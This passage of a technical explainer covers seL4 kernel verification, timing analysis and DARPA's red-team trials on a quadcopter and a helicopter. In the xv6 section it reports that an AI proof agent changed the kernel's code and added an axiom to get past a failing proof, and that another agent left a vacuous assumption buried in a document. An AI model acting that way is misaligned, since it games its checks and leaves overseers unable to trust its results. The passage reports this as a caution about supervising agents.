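Proofcraft plans to start with an easier design, the multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 with its own memory and data structures. The copies never interact. Programs on different cores communicate through shared memory and interrupts sent between cores. This design lets the proof engineers reuse most of the single-core proof, though they still have to show that the copies' resources stay separate. By 2024 they had verified the new calls for sending interrupts between cores, one core at a time. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the rest for completion in the third quarter of 2028.

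The multikernel may also be faster because it doesn't need a single lock for the whole kernel. seL4's existing multicore version uses such a lock, and Guangtao Zhu of UNSW found that it can add around 50% overhead to critical operations, according to an seL4 Foundation abstract. The multikernel's main drawback is that someone has to divide the memory among the cores in advance and that a program can't simply move to an idle core.

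In a multikernel robot, the speed monitor, motion controller and motor driver could share one core while Linux ran on the others. Until the multikernel proofs are finished, a builder who wants to rely on the theorems has to either switch off five of the Jetson TX2's six cores and run the learned policy on the same core as the monitor, or run the monitor on a separate computer.

### Faults in released versions

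Some of these assumptions have failed in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, describes fixes for three security faults, two of which affected verified configurations.

The most surprising fault was a crash on 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode, present in every earlier version. A program could map a page of memory, map the page table that leads to it, and then remove the page table, which left the program's capability for the page stale. If the program then requested cache maintenance on the page, the kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped, and the whole system crashed.

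A cache operation on an unmapped page could crash the kernel. This doesn't contradict the functional correctness proofs, which rule out kernel crashes on the assumption that cache operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. To trigger the crash, a program needed capabilities for page tables, or for raw memory from which it could make a program that had them. Microkit and CAmkES, two frameworks for building seL4 systems, don't give components access to these capabilities, so a robot built with either was probably safe from this bug. If a robot's designer had given them to the camera driver, a fault in the driver could have stopped the speed monitor along with everything else.

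The fault on 64-bit x86 processors was worse, but it was in the kernel's support for virtual machines, which the verified x86 configuration leaves out and no theorem covered. When a virtual machine failed to start running, the kernel could jump to an address chosen by an attacker and execute the attacker's code with full privilege. The attacker needed control of both the virtual machine and the program that manages it, since the virtual machine alone could not cause the failure. A builder who put the example robot on an ordinary PC processor would have had to use this unverified code, and a successful attack would have given the attacker control of the monitor, the motor driver and the kernel.

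The remaining fault affected 64-bit Arm with hypervisor mode, which the example robot uses, and its 32-bit counterpart. When switching between programs, the kernel failed to save and restore PAR_EL1, a register that holds the result of an address lookup. With precise timing, the operating system inside one virtual machine could change the value that another was about to read. The access policy doesn't allow this, but the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm didn't rule it out because the proof assumes that context switching works.

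This fault matters if the designer has moved the person detector into a second virtual machine to protect it from the learned policy. The policy's virtual machine could then have disturbed the detector's virtual machine, although it looks difficult to turn a wrong address into a forged report that nobody is near. The speed monitor and the motor driver were not at risk because they run as ordinary programs, which the fault did not affect. The Foundation rated this fault as medium and the other two as critical.

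None of the three faults contradicts a theorem, and neither do those the Foundation reported in earlier releases. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a null-pointer bug that could crash the kernel on Arm when it used hypervisor mode and several cores together. A proof of functional correctness rules out null-pointer bugs, but no such proof covers this combination. A builder who runs Linux in a virtual machine on all six cores of a Jetson TX2 is using this combination. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reports another crash, present since version 4.0.0, in the unverified virtual-machine code for x86.

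For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations and found more security problems. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues fixed in that release. Although this record is the Foundation's own, it is good evidence for the proofs, because the Foundation states plainly in the release notes when a fault affects a verified configuration. The record is less reassuring for robot builders, because the faults are mostly in virtual machines, multicore support and cache handling, and a robot that runs Linux beside its safety software is likely to use all of these.

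### What a builder can infer from the word "verified"

June Andronick, who works at Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, has warned seL4's own community against overclaiming. Inappropriate claims, she argues, could have serious consequences in real systems and would also damage the kernel's reputation. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, rejects four inferences:

- I have downloaded seL4, so I have a verified kernel. (Only some configurations have proofs.)
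- My system uses a verified configuration, so my system is verified and enforces isolation. (That also depends on its design and on how it starts up.)
- The kernel is verified, so it has no bugs. (The proofs have assumptions and a limited scope.)
- Another product is called "verified", so it has proofs like seL4's. (Some people use the word for much weaker checks, such as showing that a program never divides by zero.)

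A builder can easily make the first mistake by accident. Suppose they choose 64-bit RISC-V because it has the only finished correctness proof for MCS and its caps on processor time. The seL4 Foundation lists this configuration without floating-point support (hardware for calculating with fractions) or hypervisor mode. The motion controller would normally use floating point, and Linux needs hypervisor mode. If the builder turns on either one, the robot still runs seL4, but not the configuration that Proofcraft verified. Proofcraft is now porting the MCS proof to 64-bit Arm, which has both features, and the roadmap schedules completion for the third quarter of 2027.

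Builders can at least check for this mistake mechanically. seL4's source code includes a settings file for each verified configuration, and building from that file produces the exact C code that the proofs cover.

No such file exists for the second mistake. If, to make testing easier, someone gives the Linux virtual machine a capability for the motors and forgets to remove it, the kernel will let Linux drive the motors, bypassing the speed monitor. Andronick advises dividing the system into components, isolating them, and proving correct the few that everything else depends on. For the example robot, those are at least the speed monitor and the motor driver.

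### The verified xv6 kernel

A recent proof of a different kernel suggests that many of seL4's assumptions are not permanent. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the verification of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and AI agents wrote the proofs. The agents' subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including rented computers.

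The proof covers the finished binary from the moment the power comes on, including the start-up code, the assembly, eight cores running at once, interrupts, address translation and a disk controller that uses DMA. It implies that arbitrary programs can't corrupt the kernel's memory. It also implies that if somebody types "echo hello world", the only output the system can produce is "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages.

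Their method gives every piece of memory an owner. In the notation of separation logic, a ↦ v means that address a holds the value v and that only the code that holds this fact may use the address. Suppose two cores both want to add 1 to a shared counter. The counter belongs to the lock while the lock is free. A core that takes the lock also receives ownership of the counter, adds 1, and returns ownership when it releases the lock. The prover can therefore check the addition as if there were only one core, and a general theorem shows that pieces checked this way work together in any order. The same scheme covers DMA. The disk driver lends a buffer to the disk controller, and the kernel may not use it until the controller has finished.

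The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in its text-search program, grep. Several were in areas that seL4's proofs assume are correct. xv6 did not clear old instructions from the processor's cache before starting a new program, so the processor could have executed leftover code from a previous one. The start-up code omitted a setting that real hardware needs. Nobody had noticed because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator that has the setting on by default. In another bug, the kernel changed the record of a finished process's parent during cleanup without holding the lock that protects that record. The proof failed at that step because the code did not own what it was changing.

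The theorem's largest remaining assumption is the model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used an existing formal description of RISC-V processors and wrote their own models of shared memory and devices. The existing description also had a bug in which one core could bring back a page of memory that another core had just removed from use, as with the stale translation that could let Linux overwrite the robot's speed limit.

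To check the whole model, they compared it with an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor design. The 77 test programs exposed 35 discrepancies. For example, the model's disk completed requests in the order it received them, while the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. They corrected the model's disk and repaired the proofs, but a few known discrepancies remain, and testing can't rule out others.

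The agents also needed supervision. One agent couldn't prove a function correct because it hadn't noticed a bug in the function, so it changed the kernel's code and added a new axiom to get around this. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about recovering from power failures was vacuous, since it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that they hadn't read in full. The proof checker could not catch the error, just as it can't catch a mistake in a specification.

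The table compares what the two sets of proofs cover. The seL4 column combines its best results from different configurations.

| Matter | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly and start-up code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Compiler | Proofs of the binary in some configurations | Proof of the binary |
| TLB and cache management | Assumed correct | Proved against the hardware model |
| DMA | Assumed absent or harmless | Proved for one disk controller and its driver |
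| Several cores | Not covered | Proved for eight |
| Hardware matches the model | Assumed | Assumed, with tests |
| Information leaks between programs | Proved absent, except through timing and other channels outside the model | Not covered |

The Foundation had already written that removing the assumptions about assembly and low-level hardware management should be possible, but that combining the techniques in one framework was a significant scientific challenge. The work on xv6 shows that this can now be done quickly for a kernel of roughly seL4's size. Nobody has yet done it for seL4, whose proofs use a different logic.

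Updating a proof when the code changes also takes less work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and the typical update took 35 minutes of agent time. If that carries over to seL4, the short list of verified configurations could grow much faster than it has so far.

The DMA problem is only partly solved, however. xv6's disk driver is inside the kernel, and the correctness proof covers it along with everything else. A robot builder would much rather leave the camera and graphics drivers unverified and rely on the IOMMU to contain them. That requires a proof about the IOMMU, which the xv6 work doesn't provide.

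The xv6 theorem also doesn't guarantee that the kernel makes progress, just as seL4's 2009 specification allowed a kernel that stayed idle forever. If such a kernel stopped running the robot's speed monitor, every invariant would still hold, but the wheels would keep turning at the last speed the monitor approved.

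## Deadlines: timing analysis and limits on processor time

A kernel that never runs the speed monitor is an extreme case. More often, a program runs but its commands arrive late, which can make even a correct command dangerous. Suppose the example robot's gripper is 10 millimetres to the left of its target. Every 20 milliseconds, the motion controller reads the position and orders a move that cancels the whole error. The gripper reaches the target after one step if each move happens immediately. But if each move happens one step late, the error in millimetres is 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and so on. The gripper swings from side to side forever, although each command was correct for the reading it was based on. The danger of late braking is more obvious, since each tenth of a second of delay added 36 centimetres to the distance at which the example robot must detect a person.

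A functionally correct kernel can still miss deadlines, because its specification describes what the kernel does but not how long it takes. If someone added a loop to every kernel call that counted to ten billion and threw away the result, the code would still match its specification, but the robot's commands would arrive many seconds late. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) also points out that proving a kernel behaves as specified does not show that it does so in time.

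A builder who wants to guarantee deadlines needs an upper bound on how long the kernel can take and a way to stop less important programs from using too much processor time.

### How analysts bound the kernel's running time

The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a piece of code is the longest it can take to run. WCET analysis calculates an upper bound on this time from the binary, because testing alone may miss the slowest case.

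The analysis tool first extracts a control-flow graph, which shows the basic blocks (stretches of instructions with no branches) and the possible jumps between them. A timing model of the processor assigns each block a time in clock cycles. The analyst must also supply a limit on how often each loop can repeat. The tool then searches for the slowest route through the graph.

Here is a toy kernel call that sends a message:

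| Block | Cost in cycles | How often it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the kernel | 20 | once |
| Copy one word of the message | 30 | b times, at most 8 |
| Wake the receiver | 10 | c times |
| Report an error | 200 | d times |
| Leave the kernel | 15 | once |

The call ends by either waking the receiver or reporting an error, so c + d = 1. The tool has to maximise

20 + 30b + 10c + 200d + 15

where b, c and d are whole numbers. This is an integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which good solvers exist. The answer is 475 cycles, with eight words copied and then an error.

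But suppose the error occurs only when the message is empty. Then no real run can include both the copying and the error, and adding the constraint b ≤ 8(1 − d) lowers the bound to 285 cycles. Ruling out impossible routes matters because, if the bound is far too high, the builder has to buy a faster processor or leave most of the processor's time unused.

Loop limits and impossible routes are hard to find in a binary, which no longer contains much of the information in the C code, such as which pointers can refer to the same memory. In *High-assurance timing analysis for a high-assurance real-time OS*, Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017) found them in seL4's C code and carried the results over to the binary using the translation-validation tools, which link the two. Their method found all the loop limits in the kernel automatically.

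### How seL4 lost its timing analysis

*Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (Blackham, Shi and colleagues, 2011) presents the first complete worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis of a kernel that protects programs from one another. Until then, developers of systems with hard deadlines had usually done without memory protection, partly because kernels that provide it were difficult to analyse.

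The analysis required the number of cycles each instruction can take. Arm published these figures for its older 32-bit processors but stopped when it introduced cores that execute instructions out of order, even for its simpler in-order cores. It later resumed publishing them for the in-order cores. The analysis tool, Chronos, also lost its maintainers. By about 2017 nobody could reproduce the analysis, and Sillitoe and colleagues write that as a result seL4 "lost any hard real-time guarantees".

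They have now revived the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V, using a different tool, Heptane. Sillitoe, a recent graduate with no previous experience of worst-case execution time analysis, spent five to six months on it. Heptane was designed for ordinary application code, which ends by returning from its main function. A kernel call ends by switching the processor back to user mode, so Sillitoe had to modify the tool to handle that and several other features of kernel code.

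The size of the analysis was another obstacle. The kernel has only about 3,200 basic blocks, but the state of the cache when a function starts depends on the chain of calls that led to it. Heptane therefore analyses each block separately for each chain, which produces 1.5 million blocks and an integer program with 3.1 million variables. At first, Heptane never finished because it kept analysing blocks before it had the results they depended on. After Sillitoe changed the order of analysis, the complete run took about three hours.

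The result is a WCET of about 21 million cycles, or 21 milliseconds on a 1 GHz processor. This number is unreliable because Sillitoe and colleagues assumed that every loop runs ten times and that every instruction that doesn't use memory takes three cycles, and they haven't yet excluded paths through the code that can never execute. They call the numerical results "currently fairly meaningless". Heiser wrote in March 2026 that his group had re-established the analysis. This is true of the tools, but they can't yet give a builder a usable bound.

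The real instruction timings will come from the CVA6, a RISC-V processor with a public design. The team simulates each of its calculating units with random inputs and records the longest delay. A model checker, a program that examines every possible state of a design, then either proves that no delay can be longer or produces a counterexample. The team expects to finish this in the first quarter of 2027.

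The length of a few loops depends on how the builder sets up the system. One of them searches the queue in which MCS, the mixed-criticality version of seL4, keeps programs waiting for processor time. For these loops, the team will still need a formula instead of a single number, or more points at which the kernel can pause for an interrupt.

A builder can also lower the bound by restricting which kernel operations programs can use. *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, a project page from Heiser's Trustworthy Systems group, notes that destroying kernel objects usually takes longer than any other kernel operation. If no program has the capability to destroy objects after the robot has started, the builder can leave those operations out of the calculation.

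### Budgets for processor time

In standard seL4, the kernel runs whichever ready program has the highest priority. Giving the most safety-critical program the highest priority can make a less critical but more urgent program miss its deadlines. *It's Time* (Lyons and Heiser, 2016) gives the example of a drone whose flight control runs every 100 milliseconds and normally takes 10. A less critical data bus delivers a packet every 12.5 microseconds and has no buffer. If flight control has priority, the drone can lose 800 packets each time flight control runs, even though the processor has plenty of time for both.

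The bus driver therefore needs the higher priority and a limit on its processor time. MCS provides the limit through scheduling contexts, which *Scheduling-Context Capabilities* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail. A scheduling context is a kernel object with a budget C and a period T, where C ≤ T. A program can run only if it has a scheduling context with some budget left, and the kernel chooses among such programs by priority. Setting a budget requires a special capability, so an attacker who takes over Linux can't simply give Linux more time.

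If a program uses some of its budget at time t, it gets that part back at t + T. It can therefore never use more than C in any interval of length T, even after being idle. The kernel checks the remaining budget before it handles a request. Otherwise, as Heiser (2021) explained on the developers' mailing list, a program could gain extra time by calling the kernel just before its budget ran out.

Lyons and colleagues tested the limit with a Linux virtual machine that tried to use all of the processor. They gave it high priority and a budget of between 1 and 10 milliseconds in every 10, while a lower-priority program answered network messages. For budgets up to 9 milliseconds, the longest delay closely followed the budget. At the full 10 milliseconds, Linux had no effective limit, and the delays rose sharply. This is good evidence that the mechanism works on a single core, although a test can't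 show that no program will ever exceed its budget.

When a program runs out of budget, the kernel can send a timeout exception to a handler the designer has chosen. The handler might grant emergency time, lower the priority of less critical programs or stop the offending program. The slowest response that Lyons and colleagues measured on a 1 GHz Arm board took about 25 microseconds, which is short compared with most robot control loops. Heiser still thinks it is better to prevent timeouts altogether.

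### Charging for a shared server

A program could easily evade its budget if it could get other programs to do its work on their budgets. Suppose the robot keeps its list of waypoints (the places it has to drive through) in a small server program. The motion controller reads the list, and the network side updates it. If the server had its own budget, the network side could use it up by flooding the server with updates, leaving the server no time to respond when the controller needed a waypoint.

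In MCS, a server can instead have no scheduling context of its own. A client that calls it lends its scheduling context to the server until the server replies, so the kernel counts the server's processor time against the client's budget.

But the network side's budget may run out halfway through an update, while the controller is waiting for the server. The server's timeout handler can then cancel the update and restore the last consistent list, so the controller waits no longer than the largest budget of any other client, plus the time to clean up. Some other kernels use the waiting client's budget to finish the job, so a critical program has to reserve time for less critical ones.

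Lyons and colleagues tested an encryption server with two clients that asked for more work than their processor-time budgets covered. When the processor was the bottleneck, the server did work for each client in proportion to its budget. The designer still has to write the code that restores a server to a consistent state when a budget runs out mid-request, and an error in that code could leave the robot with a half-updated route.

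### Calculating when the control loop finishes

With budgets in place, a builder can calculate whether a critical program will meet its deadline. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processor time every 100 milliseconds. A network driver has higher priority, but its budget is 2 microseconds in every 10. In the worst case, the loop finishes after a time R, where

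R = B + C + ⌈R/T_d⌉ · (C_d + s)

C is the loop's own WCET, C_d and T_d are the driver's budget and period, and s is the time it takes to switch to the driver and back. B is the longest time that a lower-priority program can delay the loop, for example while the kernel finishes a request that it can't interrupt. The brackets mean rounding up, which gives the number of times the driver can run.

R is on both sides of the equation because the longer the loop takes, the more times it is interrupted. The equation can be solved by repeated substitution. If B and s are zero, the driver can run 2,000 times in 20 milliseconds and use 4 milliseconds, so the loop needs at least 24 milliseconds. In 24 milliseconds the driver can use 4.8, which raises the total to 24.8, and further substitutions converge on 25 milliseconds. This equals 20 milliseconds divided by the 80% of the processor that the driver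 leaves free.

| Situation | The loop finishes after |
|---|---|
| No driver | 20 ms |
| Driver limited to 2 µs in every 10 | 25 ms |
| The same, with 0.5 µs of switching cost per driver run | 26.7 ms |
| The same, with a kernel call of 21 ms already in progress | 54.7 ms |
| No limit on the driver, with a continuous flood of packets | Possibly never |

Gigabit Ethernet can deliver a small packet about every 0.7 microseconds. If the driver takes one microsecond to handle each packet and has no limit on its processor time, it never catches up and the control loop never runs. An attacker could cause this without breaking into the robot. With the limit, the robot loses packets but keeps control of its wheels.

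The 21 milliseconds in the table is the placeholder result for the kernel's WCET, so the true figure may be very different. It still shows why the kernel's WCET matters, because a loop that had to finish within 20 milliseconds, as in Heiser's other example, would miss its deadline before it started.

A budget of 2 microseconds is also probably too small in practice. The kernel that Lyons and colleagues describe lets a program continue only if its remaining budget is more than twice the kernel's WCET, so the WCET would have to be below one microsecond. On their 1 GHz Arm board, waking a higher-priority program took about 2.8 microseconds on average. A builder could instead choose a budget of 200 microseconds in every millisecond. The driver would still get 20% of the processor, and the loop would finish after about 25.2 milliseconds, including switching time. But the driver may have to wait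 800 microseconds for its next turn, so the network card needs a large enough buffer.

### Which parts have a proof

The functional correctness proof that Proofcraft announced on 29 June 2026 covers MCS only on 64-bit RISC-V. A month earlier, Heiser had said that MCS verification would finish in mid-2027. He was probably including the port to 64-bit Arm, which is still under way.

The proof shows that the kernel tracks budgets as its specification requires. This is useful because the budget code has had faults. In 2021, Lyons reported that the code departed from the published algorithm she had based it on, in a way that could waste much of the processor's time. *Guaranteed response time for mixed-criticality systems on seL4* (Millar, 2021) proposed changes to make MCS satisfy the assumptions behind calculations like the one above. The recent proof work also exposed some of the bugs that the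 seL4 Foundation fixed in version 16.0.0.

The proof doesn't show that any particular robot meets its deadlines. Heiser's group aims to have a formal framework for proving this by September 2027. The framework will need the kernel's worst-case execution time (WCET), and the builder will have to supply a WCET for each critical program.

The WCET analysis uses the same RISC-V configuration as the MCS proof. That configuration can't host Linux, so the first robots with proven deadlines will probably need two computers, with the control loop and the speed monitor running on a small RISC-V one. The builder must also compile the kernel without RISC-V's compressed instructions, which the analysis doesn't handle yet.

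### Interference between processor cores

Running Linux on a different core of the same chip keeps it from taking the control loop's processor time, but Linux can still slow the loop down because cores usually share a cache and the connection to main memory. If Linux processes a stream of camera images, it can push the loop's data out of the shared cache, and the loop then has to fetch the data from memory again. When both cores need memory at the same moment, one of them has to wait.

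Scheduling contexts don't prevent this because they limit how long a program runs, not how much memory traffic it causes. Suppose the loop's 20 milliseconds on a 1 GHz core include 800,000 reads from the shared cache. With the placeholder timings of Sillitoe and colleagues, a read takes 10 cycles if the data is in that cache and 100 if it isn't. If Linux evicts all of that data, the loop needs 92 milliseconds instead of 20. Because the driver also takes its share of processor time, the loop finishes after about 123 milliseconds and misses its 100-millisecond deadline, although no program has exceeded its budget.

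This is a deliberately bad case, and the real slowdown depends heavily on the chip and the programs. A builder would have to measure it on the actual board while the other cores run programs written to cause as much memory traffic as possible. Reserving part of the cache for the control loop helps, if the hardware allows it, but the cores still compete for main memory. The planned multikernel version of seL4, whose proofs are unfinished, won't solve this either, because its separate kernels share the same memory hardware. The revived WCET analysis covers only a single in-order core.

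### Whether isolation in time is necessary or sufficient

Heiser recounts a disagreement from a paper review in August 2017. He had written that temporal isolation, which prevents one program from disturbing another's timing, is necessary for mixed-criticality systems. The reviewer replied, "Wrong, temporal isolation is sufficient". These claims conflict only if the reviewer meant that it is sufficient but not necessary, since it could be both.

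Heiser argues from certification that limits on processor time are necessary, since engineers assessing a critical program can't rely on less critical ones. If the network driver can delay the control loop without limit, they have to assess the driver, and anything else that can do the same, as strictly as the loop.

Programs' use of processor time only needs to be isolated in one direction. In the drone that Lyons and Heiser describe, flight control normally uses 10% of the processor and can need up to 70%. The next most critical programs normally use 20% and can need up to 50%. Reserving enough time for both worst cases would take 120% of the processor. The designers can still use a single processor if flight control may take time from the other programs in an emergency and they can't take time from it. Complete isolation would prevent flight control from taking that time.

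The reviewer's claim is harder to defend. Suppose the builder of the example robot adds a map-building program with a higher priority than the control loop and limits it to 70% of the processor. The driver still has its 20%, which leaves the loop 10%. The loop then needs 200 milliseconds to do 20 milliseconds of work and misses every deadline, even though the kernel enforces both limits correctly. The claim is closer to true if "isolated" means that the loop has a large enough guaranteed share, but the builder still has to know the loop's WCET to calculate that share.

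## Attack trials on a quadcopter and an autonomous helicopter

The proofs and timing calculations apply to a real robot only if their assumptions hold for that robot. One way to look for broken assumptions is to give the finished machine to professional attackers. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) did this from 2012 to 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, using a small quadcopter and a full-sized autonomous helicopter.

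### How the trials worked

DARPA wanted to know whether software built with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking programs) would be much harder to break into. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, which all of them could use. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot-long, 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

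DARPA hired a "Red Team" of penetration testers, who break into systems for a living to find weaknesses. They attacked the original aircraft, then the rebuilt versions at the end of each of three 18-month phases. Few real attackers know their target as well as this team did. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes six-week assessments with full access to the source code and design documents. *DARPA's HACMS Program*, by Fisher, says the attackers also took part in design meetings.

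The rules also barred the Red Team from tampering with the hardware and at first limited it to remote attacks. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can use them on many vehicles at once. Radio jamming didn't count as a break-in, since no software can prevent it.

The Red Team compromised both original aircraft. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The helicopter was compromised in less than an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. The attackers got in through configuration mistakes and memory faults in third-party components. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, dates this test to 2013 and adds that the Red Team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it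 anywhere.

### Rebuilding the quadcopter

In the first phase, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language the company Galois created for the purpose. Ivory has no null pointers or pointer arithmetic, and every array has a fixed length, which rules out the memory faults that attackers most often exploit. The researchers also made the quadcopter authenticate messages. They proved that it drops all unauthenticated or malformed messages, and that any valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller.

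The Red Team then spent six weeks trying to break in by radio and failed. seL4 had nothing to do with this result, because the quadcopter still ran a simple operating system on a single small processor and couldn't isolate programs from one another. Authentication and memory-safe code were apparently enough to keep remote attackers out. The quadcopter's developers had added a second computer with seL4 by August 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

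The second computer, the mission computer, handled the radio link and encryption, and ran camera software on Linux inside a virtual machine. The researchers deliberately left the camera software unverified because real systems nearly always have parts that are impractical to rewrite. The original processor became the flight computer, which stabilized the quadcopter and controlled its motors.

This time the attackers started with root access to the Linux virtual machine, so they could run any code there. Fisher and colleagues report that after six weeks the Red Team had not broken out of the virtual machine or disturbed the vehicle's operation. In one test the attackers destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was in the air, and the quadcopter kept flying normally.

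A demonstration in April 2017 compared this version with one that had a flaw in the separation between Linux and the rest of the mission computer. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, describes both flights. On the flawed version, the attackers reached the encryption keys from inside Linux, replaced them with their own, locked out the operator and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". On the seL4 version, they found only blank memory where the keys should have been. They then started so many copies of a program that Linux crashed, but the operator restarted it from the ground within seconds. The demonstration shows how an attacker can get from a camera to the motors when nothing separates them, but because it was staged, it can't show how common such flaws are.

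### The helicopter's architecture

The helicopter also has a mission computer and a flight computer. Its original mission software was a single application of about 87,000 lines, running on Linux. Boeing first moved all of it, unchanged, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says this step alone adds no security, because an attacker who gets into the virtual machine still has access to all the mission software. Security improved when Boeing split the application into separate partitions and rewrote the critical ones to run directly on seL4.

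The final mission computer had these main parts:

| Part | Code | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | New | Discards messages that don't come from an approved ground station |
| Permission manager | New | Checks that the ground station may give this kind of command |
| Flight manager | New | Handles routes and sends commands to the flight computer |
| Geofence | New | Keeps the helicopter inside a permitted area |
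| Camera software | Mostly original, in a Linux virtual machine | Operates the camera and reports where it is pointing |
| Data recorder | Original, in another Linux virtual machine | Stores flight data on a USB drive |

seL4 didn't support the flight computer's PowerPC processor, so the flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system without comparable proofs. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer. Boeing rewrote the parts of the flight software that handle routes and communication, but kept the original C code for the innermost control loop.

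Neither aircraft had a complete proof of the isolation that the Red Team was attacking. The helicopter's mission computer had an Intel Core i7 processor, and in September 2017, seven months after the helicopter's final demonstration, the seL4 team was still closing gaps in the proof of the kernel's C code for 64-bit Intel processors. seL4 had a finished proof of functional correctness for the quadcopter's Arm processor by the end of the programme, but it has no integrity proof for 32-bit Arm in hypervisor mode, which the quadcopter needed to run Linux.

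DARPA writes that the attackers on the helicopter were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". This is an overstatement, because seL4's isolation theorems didn't yet cover these machines. The trials are good evidence for seL4's design and the quality of its code, which the Intel and Arm versions partly share, but weaker evidence for the value of the theorems.

### The flight of February 2017

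Boeing first flew the helicopter with the new mission software in July 2015, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. This shows that the extra isolation didn't slow the mission computer enough to matter. It is much weaker evidence that seL4 suits fast control loops, because those ran on the flight computer.

On 9 February 2017 the helicopter took off from Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew a route around nearby hills. A safety pilot was on board but didn't touch the controls. The demonstration included two attacks on the mission computer.

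For the USB attack, the Red Team plugged a malicious maintenance device into the data recorder's socket. The device carried a virus designed to spread from the recorder to the rest of the mission computer and fold the camera away. The attack worked on the original software, which had no internal barriers. On the rebuilt helicopter, the virus stayed in the data recorder's partition and couldn't affect the camera or the flight.

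Boeing's own engineers wrote the camera attack to imitate a supplier that delivers malicious software. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles whatever point the camera is aimed at. The altered camera software reported a false point, on a mountain outside the permitted area. seL4 could not stop this message, because the camera software is supposed to report where the camera is aimed. The geofence stopped the attack. It continually compared the helicopter's position and velocity with a rectangle on the map. Before the helicopter could cross the edge, the geofence ordered it to circle where it was.

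The geofence is a run-time monitor, like the warehouse robot's speed monitor, so seL4 could protect it from tampering but couldn't make its code or its position readings correct. The geofence also set no maximum or minimum height, and the false camera reports could still have steered the helicopter within its rectangle.

Accounts of this flight disagree on some details. DARPA says two test pilots were on board and describes the Red Team trying to hack the helicopter in the air. Rockwell Collins mentions one safety pilot and attacks the teams had prepared in advance. If the attacks were prepared, the flight was more of a demonstration than a test, and the six-week assessments are better evidence.

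### The DEF CON challenge

In August 2021 DARPA invited anyone at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, to try to take over the quadcopter. Programme manager Ray Richards says in Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* that nobody succeeded. Attackers could still break into the camera software, but they could not get from there to the flight commands. Safety rules required the organisers to disable the quadcopter for flight, so the challenge tested only whether anyone could take control of its computers.

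No number of failed attacks can prove that the software is "unhackable", the word Air Force Magazine uses for it. Suppose the quadcopter has one serious flaw, and a team as good as the Red Team has a 50% chance of finding it in six weeks. Two such assessments would both miss the flaw a quarter of the time. Visitors to a convention have only a few days, and DARPA could not ensure that the best attackers took part.

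Failed attacks are still useful evidence about what the proofs leave out, such as drivers, start-up code and configuration mistakes. In its final report, as quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the Red Team found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components it assessed. It described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack", a more careful claim than DARPA's or the magazine's. Nearly everything else published about the trials comes from people who funded or did the work.

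### Which change stopped which attack

The researchers changed many things at once, so a comparison between the original and the rebuilt aircraft can't show how much the kernel contributed. The individual attacks are more informative:

| Attack | What stopped it | seL4's part |
|---|---|---|
| Radio attack on the quadcopter in the first phase | Authentication and memory-safe code | None |
| Attack from inside the camera's virtual machine | Isolation, with the keys and flight commands kept outside Linux | Enforced the isolation |
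| Virus from the USB device | Isolation of the data recorder | Enforced the isolation |
| False camera reports | The geofence | Protected the geofence's code and data |

The published trials don't isolate the kernel's own effect. To measure it, DARPA would have needed a second copy of each rebuilt aircraft, with the same partitions, programming language and authentication but with conventional software separating the virtual machines. If the Red Team had broken out of a virtual machine on that copy but not on the seL4 version, the difference could be attributed to the kernel. Conventional software might well have survived six weeks too, although the attackers would have had far more code to search for mistakes.

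To check that they had defined the partitions and channels correctly, the HACMS researchers described each aircraft's programs and connections in a formal model and analysed it with a tool called Resolute. One claim was that the quadcopter executes only commands from its ground station. Resolute starts at the component that executes commands and follows every incoming connection backwards. A path is acceptable if it leads to the decryption program, which lets through only authenticated messages. If someone adds a direct connection from the camera's virtual machine to the flight computer, Resolute finds a path that bypasses decryption, and the check fails.

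Another tool then generated the seL4 configuration from the same model. This reduces the risk of a leftover capability like the one that let Linux drive the warehouse robot's motors. Some risk remains, because most of that tool had not been proved correct and programmers were still responsible for some connections.

### Properties that an architecture can enforce

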